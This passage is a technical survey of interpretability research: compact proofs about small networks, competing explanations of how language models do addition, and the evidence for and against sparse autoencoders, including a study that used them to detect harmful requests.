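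Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found two ways in which networks departed from the explanation. In some, the direction a varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The 55 networks with neither fault had an average guarantee of 91.7%, while the other 45 averaged close to zero. The explanation is therefore nearly complete where it applies. But the average over all 100 networks, 50.4%, is the better measure of how much it covers, because the researchers identified the faults partly by investigating failed proofs.

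Networks in which *a* varied also tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, so they had probably settled on a poorer solution. This is some evidence that training favours the tidy arrangement here but often fails to reach it. The explanation also covered a smaller share of networks for another group. It failed for 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects, and for 78% of those trained on only the even permutations of five.

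A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation. The coset explanation describes real features of all 100 networks, including the 45 that the vector-set explanation doesn't cover, yet its guarantee was 0%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made this guarantee lower than necessary, because there is no mechanical way to turn an informal explanation into a proof. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence in an explanation's favor, since it is hard to get by luck.

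### Interventions that could not tell the explanations apart

Stander and colleagues had also tested the coset explanation by altering their networks in several ways and predicting the effects. The results matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of this group are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so a network cannot use the coset method. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

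| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Use absolute values instead of removing negatives | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

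The changes had the same kind of effect in both columns. Stander and colleagues had emphasised that taking absolute values greatly reduced the loss, because they saw no reason for this in the matrix explanation. But the loss also fell, from 0.0711 to 0.0045, in the networks that added modulo 53. These experiments could have refuted the coset explanation, but their results did little to support it, because networks that use another method produce similar results. An intervention can favour one explanation over its rivals only if they predict a different result.

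### Larger networks

Compact proofs have not yet given a useful guarantee for a whole language model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identified the main obstacle as small, patternless errors that accumulate. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which these errors all add up and each later layer magnifies them. If every layer can double the existing error and adds a new error of 1, the proven limit on the total error after ten layers is 1,023, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

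Another obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new proof for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which describes the activations in many layers as combinations of features from one learned list. A single procedure could then turn any network's crosscoder into a proof. When the researchers tried this on small language models that write children's stories, they obtained meaningful limits on the error within individual MLP layers, but the limits for a full model were too loose to guarantee anything.

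Much of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron at once. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. Penalising this overlap while training the crosscoder raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the activations, and to 80% with about 20% more error. The simpler description is easier to use in a proof, but simplifying it beyond a certain point makes it less accurate.

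## How language models add two numbers

Language models can do simple arithmetic although nobody designs a method for it. Given "226 − 68 =", Llama3-8B, a model that Meta released in 2024, produces 158 in one step. Two groups of researchers have explained how such models calculate. One found a large collection of partial rules, while the other found numbers arranged on circles and concluded that language models use the Clock, the algorithm that researchers first proposed for small networks doing modular addition and have since revised. The groups studied some of the same models, so the messy explanation and the neat one can be compared almost directly.

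GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and the Llama 3 family (2024) are old compared with current models, and most of the detailed results come from versions with 6 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their weights are public, and each model represents every whole number up to at least 360 as a single token, which makes sums easier to study. The results may not carry over to much larger models, or to models that split numbers into digits.

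### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. The researchers used activation patching between problems such as "21 + 17 =" and "226 − 68 =" to find the parts of the network that mattered. They then plotted how strongly individual neurons responded to each pair of numbers up to 300.

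In the first MLP layer, neurons respond to properties of each number. One responds to numbers above 100, so it should be active for 226, and another responds to numbers that end in 8, so it should be active for 68. Three attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the prompt, where the second half of the network computes the answer. At that position, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond whenever the first number is even, as 226 is. Neurons that depend on only one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead of directly promoting an answer.

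Many neurons should contribute little to this problem. One promotes 0 when the two numbers are the same. Another responds when the answer is a multiple of 8, which 158 is not. No single neuron identifies 158, but small boosts from many neurons together make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model uses neither a proper algorithm nor a memorised table of answers.

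The circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operations. This supports the partial rules less than it seems to, because the circuit contains every MLP layer in full and leaves out only attention heads. A different account of what happens inside the MLPs would get the same score. The score is also based on the ratio of the right answer's logit to the highest logit, which can be close to 1 even when the model would answer wrongly. If the right answer has a logit of 24 and a wrong one has 25, the ratio is 0.96.

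The evidence from single neurons is more relevant. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Nikankin and colleagues compared these neurons with a long list of possible rules and matched 91% of the neurons to at least one. To test a rule that covers k problems, they took the k problems to which the neuron contributed most and checked whether the rule covered at least 60% of them. This test is much easier to pass for a broad rule than for a narrow one. Half of all problems have an even first number, for example, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still score about 50% on that rule.

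They also tested whether the rules matter. When they switched off all the neurons matched to one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. Some of the remaining accuracy presumably came from other rules that applied to the same problems. In a second test, they worked out which rules should apply to each problem and switched off neurons matched to several of those rules at once. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons matched to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. These results are the strongest support for the account, because the researchers could tell from a problem's numbers which neurons the model needed to solve it.

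### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They began with how GPT-J represents a single number. After the first layer, part of the representation rose steadily with the number, and other parts repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because our number system is decimal, and fitted the activations for a number a with

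h(a) = C × B(a), where

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the first entry places it along a line. With only one circle, the numbers would lie along a coil, like a spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a helix. C is a table of fitted coefficients that turns these nine values into GPT-J's 4,096 activations.

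A network could add two numbers in this form by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 37 is at 252° and 45 is at 180°. These add up to 432°, which is the same position as 72°, where every number ending in 2 sits. On the circle with period 100, they are at 133.2° and 162°, which add up to 295.2°, the position of 82.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum, replaced the activations for the first number with the helix formula's values for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real activations. Their baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. With the same number of dimensions as the helix, it raised the logit by only 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order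 had no such effect, so the formula cannot fit just any data.

They then tried the helix on five other tasks. The table gives the rise in the correct answer's logit.

| Task | Real activations | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
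| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix does better than PCA on addition, subtraction and remainders but worse on the other three tasks. On division by 5 it does no better than a polynomial, which has no circles. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the answer is simply a and the helix still falls about a third short of the effect of the real activations. GPT-J therefore seems to store something about numbers that the formula doesn't capture. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge this and claim only that the helix is enough for addition.

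### Why the periods prove little by themselves

Periods of 2, 5 and 10 are so common in representations of numbers that finding them is weak evidence of a mathematical algorithm. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them in every system they examined, including several designs of language model and much older methods that only assign a list of numbers to each word. The same periods appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

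Fu and colleagues also proved that a strong period of 10 doesn't guarantee that a network can easily read off a number's last digit. Their proof places each number at

A × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit).

If A is 1 and B is tiny, numbers with the same last digit form tight groups. If B is also 1, then 19 is at 9 + 1 = 10 and 28 is at 8 + 2 = 10, so they are in the same place despite their different last digits. The strength of the period depends only on A, so it is the same in both cases. Fu and colleagues saw this in practice when they trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM had a stronger period of 10 than the transformer, but a simple classifier did no better than guessing when it tried to recover the last digit from the LSTM's representations. With the transformer, the classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is guessing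 and 100 is perfect.

The patching results matter much more to the helix account than the discovery of the periods, because they show that GPT-J's later layers can use a number represented as a helix.

### From two helices to one

The patching tests concern the numbers being added. To study the addition itself, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The formula for a + b fitted the activations there well, and at some layers it did better than PCA with 27 dimensions. They concluded that attention heads copy the two helices to this position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into an answer.

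"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" calls the helix fit compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. The fit is good evidence about how the models represent the answer, but weaker evidence about how they calculate it. A model that got the sum from a list of partial rules could also store the result on a helix, since it already stores numbers that way. Researchers studying networks that compose permutations had a similar problem, because the matrix for the right answer can appear in a network that never multiplies matrices.

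Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore examined GPT-J's neurons as well. About 1% of them, 4,587 in all, were enough for the model to answer 80% of the problems correctly. They described the input to each neuron by a formula that adds up straight-line and wave terms in a, b and a + b:

Σ cₜ t + Σ cₜ,ₚ cos(2π(t − dₜ,ₚ)/P),

where t stands for a, b or a + b in turn, and P for each of the four periods. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas gave roughly 75% of the performance.

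The neat account is no longer short at this level, because each formula has 27 adjustable numbers and the whole set has about 124,000. The formulas also contain a + b, so they can't explain how the network obtains the sum. Neurons in the earlier of these layers depend more on the terms in a and b, and those in later layers depend more on the terms in a + b, which fits the proposed order of events. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model gets from a and b to a + b by using the Clock's trigonometric identities, but they report that they could not isolate this calculation. Researchers had made the same inference about the first Clock network, and later work cast doubt on that inference.

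The fit for the sum was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified method, and that the Clock could be one of several methods working together.

### Approximate sums and last digits in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a version of the model in which 30 million units that are easier to interpret replace the MLP neurons. They then traced how the active units influence one another on a particular prompt, and tested the resulting hypotheses by altering the original model.

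*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes two parallel paths that the model uses to add 36 and 59. One combines rough values, such as "about 40" and "about 60", and gets a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the answer ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

This result is less certain than a single clean example makes it look. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say they chose their published examples from these successes, and that even those examples capture only a small part of the mechanism.

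Still, all three accounts describe separate components for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. On the helix, the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit, while the line and the circle with period 100 give the approximate size. In the bag of heuristics, some neurons respond to a range such as 150 to 180 and others to a final digit. For 226 − 68, the range alone allows 31 answers, and the final digit 8 narrows them to 158, 168 and 178.

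### Partial rules that add up to a rotation

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far on how the neat and messy accounts fit together. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one MLP layer, that contribute heavily to addition. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead reduced it only to 86%.

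The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers took part in the study, uses 6 + 8 to explain the arrangement. The group with period 2 determines that the sum is even, the group with period 5 that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and the group with period 10 that its last digit is 4. The possible sums are then 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the groups with longer periods can narrow the choice to 14.

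Within a group, each neuron contributes an arrow in the plane of that group's circle. The neuron's weights fix the line the arrow lies on, and its activation sets the arrow's length and its direction along that line. The arrows add up to one that points roughly at the right position on the circle. For example, to find the time four hours after 18:00, the arrows in the group with period 5 should add up to one pointing at the position for 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

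Someone looking at one of these neurons would probably describe it as a partial rule. Two of them, for instance, distinguish odd sums from even ones, and switching off both shifts probability from the right answer to the numbers on either side of it. The combined output of a group of neurons looks like a point moving around a circle. Both descriptions are accurate, and a researcher needs both to know which neurons are involved and that together they produce an angle.

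This also gives the Clock some support it lacked before. The Clock depends on multiplying the two numbers' coordinates, and each MLP neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums, passes one through a simple function, and multiplies the results. When the task involved hours of the day, 17 of the 28 neurons computed one sum mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add, as a Clock would require. In ordinary addition, however, all 28 neurons mixed both numbers in both sums. Multiplying mixed sums still produces the terms the Clock needs, but it also produces others that would have to cancel. GPT-J's neurons don't multiply in this way, so GPT-J must add numbers by some other method.

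The accounts therefore mostly describe different levels of the same process, but their main conclusions go further and conflict. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic without an algorithm, but most of their results could also come from many neurons that together carry out an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use one particular algorithm, but they have not found its central step. Some of the rules also do not correspond to any part of the helix. For example, the subtraction neuron responds to multiples of 8, but none of the helix's four circles has a period of 8. The description "multiples of 8" is also approximate, because the ten numbers that the neuron promotes most strongly are all multiples of 16.

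### Which account predicts mistakes

An explanation of how a model adds should also explain when it gets sums wrong, and the helix explanation does this better. When GPT-J answered a sum with the wrong number, that number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%.

Numbers that differ by 10 occupy the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so their positions differ only on the line and the largest circle. Suppose a network scored each answer by adding up the cosines of its angular distances from the right answer on all four circles. The right answer would score 4, an answer off by 10 would score 3.81, and an answer off by 1 would score only 1.12. A person making a rough estimate, however, would be more likely to be off by 1 than by 10.

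Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out this explanation after seeing the errors, but they had already chosen the periods for other reasons. They also considered whether GPT-J was failing to carry a 1. If it were, answers that were 10 too low should have come more often from problems whose last digits add up to 10 or more, but they did not. The helix doesn't explain why answers were more often too low than too high, so the researchers had to add the assumption that the model has a general tendency towards smaller numbers.

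Because Claude adds along parallel paths, we would expect it to make the same kind of mistake. If the rough path for 36 + 59 had given 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, not the correct 95.

The bag of heuristics has been less successful at explaining mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that a model fails when too few rules apply to a problem. But in a sample of 50 problems Llama3-8B got right and 50 it got wrong, more rule neurons applied to the problems it got wrong. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly higher for the problems the model got right, but this comes close to restating that it got them right. The comparison with the helix is not entirely fair, because Llama3-8B makes far fewer addition mistakes than GPT-J, and the sample was small.

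### Months, weekdays and word problems

Language models represent the months on a circle, with December next to January. To find the month six months after August, a model could move halfway round this circle. Anyone who liked the Clock would probably have predicted that models do this, and Feucht and colleagues tested that prediction.

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a circle but doesn't use the circle to calculate. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching. When they copied the internal result from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, it answered February. The circle for the answer appears only in later layers, after the addition.

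This two-step method explains errors that movement round a circle would not. The model answered every question correctly when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% of those that went past December. If it simply moved round the months, passing December would be no harder than passing June. It often computed the right sum but failed to convert it to a month. When Feucht and colleagues took the internal result from month questions the model had got wrong and copied it into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of cases.

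Both accounts of ordinary addition do fairly well on this new task. The model uses its usual decimal circles for months, weekdays and hours, as the helix account suggested it might. It also uses many of the same neurons. Switching off the 28 addition neurons reduced accuracy on months from 81% to 37% for intervals of up to a year. But neither account predicted the conversion step, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model performs it. Their weekday results made sense only if Monday counted as 5 in one experiment and Saturday as 0 in another, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

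In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) separately tested the bag of heuristics on new formats by giving three small Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Many of the most important neurons in the later layers were the same in all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in code or words but failed on it in symbols, the researchers copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

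Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one arithmetic circuit, and that failures come from how the circuit is activated. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because some of the neurons they copied promote particular answers, so their activations from a successful run may already contain the answer. Copying them would then correct the failed run even if the model calculates answers differently in the two formats. The result does show that the later layers turn an answer into output in much the same way in both formats.

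The rules were less stable across formats than the neurons. When Naganna and colleagues labelled each shared neuron separately in the three formats, the labels matched exactly for only 30.6% of neurons on average, and for 53.9% in addition problems. Many neurons had several labels, and partial agreement was much higher. But a researcher who found that a neuron followed a certain rule in symbolic sums could not assume that it followed exactly the same rule in a word problem.

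Predictions for other models are harder still. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B, which stores each digit as a separate token, must need extra steps to combine them. Fu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on addition alone. When each number was a single token, whether the model developed usable circles depended on the method that adjusted its weights during training.

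## Sparse autoencoders and the assumption that features are few and linear

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a larger network's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise. They don't need to choose a task first, as they did when they looked for the neurons that Llama uses for addition. Because the autoencoder's training rewards explanations with few parts, finding such explanations is weak evidence that the larger network really has those parts.

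### One direction for each concept

The method rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims. Every concept that a language model represents has its own direction, and the model's state is a simple sum of a few of these directions:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ.

Here x is the state, each f is the direction of one concept (a feature), and each a measures how strongly that concept is present. For any one input, nearly all the a's are zero. The number of features, m, can be much larger than the number of dimensions, because a space with many dimensions has room for many directions that are almost at right angles. This arrangement, called superposition, would explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

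A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from examples of x. One part of it, the encoder, computes a coefficient z for each dictionary entry, and the other part, the decoder, adds up the entries in those proportions to give an approximation x̂. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term measures accuracy as the squared distance between the state and its approximation. The second measures simplicity as the total size of the coefficients. The researcher settles what Sober calls the weighting problem by choosing the number λ, which sets how much accuracy to trade for simplicity. Some newer designs limit the number of active entries instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 entries for the small language model Gemma-2-2B, whose state has 2,304 numbers. In one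 of the main comparisons, about 160 entries were active at a time.

The simplicity term can split a single feature of the network into several dictionary entries. Suppose a network has one direction for the letter P and another, at right angles to it, for computer code. A P in ordinary text puts the state at (1, 0), code without a P puts it at (0, 1), and a P in code puts it at (1, 1). A dictionary with only these two directions describes all three cases exactly, and its penalty for a P in code is λ × (1 + 1), or 2λ. Now add a third entry, also of length 1, that points halfway between the other two. It alone can describe a P in code with a coefficient of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ with no loss of accuracy. Training will therefore favor the larger dictionary, in which the original P entry is active only for a P in ordinary text and the new entry is active for a P in code.

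Researchers call this feature splitting, and it happens in practice. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention a language model for which an autoencoder learned dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts.

### What the dictionaries contain

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the papers that introduced the method for language models. Early work on small transformers found entries for things such as DNA sequences and legal terminology, and researchers later trained dictionaries for much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Nobody can read tens of thousands of entries, so a second language model usually describes each one from the texts that activate it most. A good description should let a reader predict which other texts activate the entry. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, these predictions were right about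 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A dictionary entry that people can describe may still be the wrong unit. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared ones that were equally accurate. Small dictionaries with many active entries contained dots and fragments, intermediate ones contained what looked like pen strokes, and large ones with few active entries contained something close to whole digits. Researchers can't use accuracy to choose among these, and choosing by sparsity favours the whole digits, which come close to a list of memorised examples.

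Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. Korznikov and colleagues cite several findings that the features depend heavily on the random numbers that training starts with. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that two dictionaries can function alike without containing the same features.

### Counting bits instead of active entries

Ayonrinde and colleagues would replace sparsity with description length. To send a friend the state of a network, one has to say which entries are active and how strongly. If L₀ of the D entries are active and each coefficient takes B bits, this needs at most about

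L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits. A dictionary for GPT-2 with 25,000 entries, 65 active entries and 7-bit coefficients takes about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers in the state. The sparsest possible dictionary would have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, and only one would ever be active. It explains nothing, but sparsity alone would choose it. The formula gives it about 2,006 bits, so description length rejects it. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied two terms that the formula adds.) The comparison flatters the ordinary dictionary a little, because it is the only one of the three that loses information.

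The shortest description of the handwritten digits used the pen strokes. Sparsity always favours feature splitting, but description length favours it only when the two features are strongly correlated, as in the earlier example of French and legal texts.

Description length also allows hierarchies, which sparsity always penalises. Suppose 20% of texts are about animals and half of those are about birds. A sparse dictionary will use two entries that are never on together, "bird" and "other animal", with an average of 0.2 active entries per text. An alternative is to use an entry for "animal" and encode whether "bird" is on only when "animal" is on. This raises the average to 0.3 active entries but shortens the description from 0.938 bits per text to 0.922, and it keeps the fact that birds are animals.

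These answers are better than the ones sparsity gives, but they are still about the shortest way to describe the data. A network might recognise digits without using strokes. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each entry separately, so that the meaning of several active entries is just their separate meanings put together. A dictionary of 25,000 entries has more than 300 million pairs, and nobody could learn how each pair interacts. That is a good reason to hope that features add up, but it doesn't make a network more likely to work that way.

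### Circles and spokes

Some concepts don't seem to fit on a single line. Engels and colleagues count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation divides it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. They found such features by looking for groups of dictionary entries that point in similar directions. A few entries could together describe a whole circle, but the penalty favors a separate entry for each part, as it does for the letter P. When Engels and colleagues recombined the entries in each group, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century formed circles in GPT-2. Days and months also formed circles in the larger Mistral 7B.

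They also concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions about days and months. Feucht and colleagues later found that a model closely related to Llama 3 8B converts months to ordinary numbers before adding, so the role of the circles is still disputed.

The circle may also be too neat a description. If the space between Monday and Tuesday means something, such as Monday evening, moving a model's state smoothly round the circle should change its behaviour smoothly. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. It changed more smoothly when they moved the state in a late layer, where they expect the model to be preparing its output.

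They then looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart on the circle, but sentences that gave a time and a day moved the state by at most 6.3°. Phrases with nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the state along the circle had almost no effect on the hour at which the model expected a train to leave, while an equally large push off the circle changed it by one or two hours. In nearly 33,000 excerpts from ordinary web text, the states clustered round the seven days and left the gaps empty.

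A dictionary with one entry per day may describe weekdays more accurately than a continuous circle does, but seven unrelated entries would leave out the order of the days, which is clearly visible in the model's state. Researchers found that the circle was also incomplete only by testing between the points they had used to draw it.

### Accurate dictionaries with the wrong entries

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether a dictionary that is both sparse and accurate has to be the right one. They made artificial data that fits the linear assumption exactly, adding up about 20 directions for each data point from a list of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

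When every direction was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance. One of them found only 3 of the 3,200 true directions, even though an entry counted as a match if it was within about 37° of the true one. The fourth design, which allows exactly the same number of active entries for every input, found 99.9% of the directions. The researchers then made some directions much more common than others, as concepts are in real text. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. But the fourth found only 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common ones. So the method can work when its assumption is true, but the usual measure of accuracy doesn't show whether it has worked.

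For a real network nobody has a list of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with restricted ones, including some whose entries had to stay close to randomly chosen directions. The restricted dictionaries did almost as well:

| Test | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
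| Detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The entries that had to stay close to random directions were less random than this suggests. Each could turn by up to 37° during training, so an entry that started at a right angle to a useful direction could end up within 53° of it. When the researchers fixed the entries completely, the variance explained dropped to 0.58 and the score for changing facts dropped to about 0.6, so learning the directions clearly matters. But a dictionary with completely fixed entries could still match an ordinary one at detecting concepts, and in one setting both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance.

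### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead of the dictionary. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the finished model, on the untrained model, and on versions in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights. As a control, they fed the finished model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so the same word gave the model a different input each time.

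They sampled 100 entries from each dictionary. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each entry, then tried to identify from the description which marked words activated it. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models, while the control scored close to chance.

Untrained networks haven't learned any concepts, so something else must explain the descriptions' scores. Most of the entries for random networks responded to one word or a few. One that responded to "small" got a description about adjectives of size. Another responded to "Stark", in Tony Stark and Starkville, and got a description about nouns for people or bodies with authority. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already consists of sparse pieces, and that random weights preserve or even exaggerate this structure.

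They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. They also measured how many different words activated each entry. The trained models' entries responded to more varied words in later layers, but the random models' entries did not. The scores researchers had been reporting didn't reflect this difference.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, want to turn such comparisons into a standard statistical test. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. To avoid the equivalent mistake, a researcher would apply the same method to the real network and to B randomised copies, and calculate

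p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

If the real network beats all 20 copies, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one copy matches or beats it, p doubles and the result is no longer significant.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on linear probes in BERT, an older language model. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's state, trained to detect some property. Probes for whether a film review was favourable did better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

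They did not apply the test to sparse autoencoders, which would take a lot of computing time. Each of the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one processor, so 20 randomised copies would take 240 hours for a single layer. Méloux and colleagues also call beating random networks a very low bar. A dictionary of pen strokes and a dictionary of whole digits might both pass. Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that most questions in interpretability have many answers that fit the evidence equally well. They say researchers should report that uncertainty instead of one explanation.

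### A comparison with linear probes

Researchers can also judge a dictionary by its usefulness. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. A linear probe can use every number in the model's state, so it might pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. The researchers expected a detector that used only a few dictionary entries to capture just the main concepts, and therefore to work better on unfamiliar requests. Their reasoning resembles the case for fitting a straight line instead of a parabola when data are scarce.

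The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others that came from different sources and used different jailbreaks. The score was the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single dictionary entry could fit even the training examples. About 20 entries together could, and they also worked on new requests of a familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the simplicity of this detector was supposed to help.

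Part of the reason was that the autoencoder discards information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed state x̂, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar requests, it would therefore rank about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. Someone who tested only familiar requests would have mistaken the reconstruction error for harmless noise.

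The dictionary was useful for finding a flaw in the data. An entry for question marks separated harmless requests from harmful ones suspiciously well, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could reveal such flaws about as well. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that probes built on autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler ones, even in difficult conditions. After these and other disappointing results, the Google DeepMind team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

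### The defenders' replies

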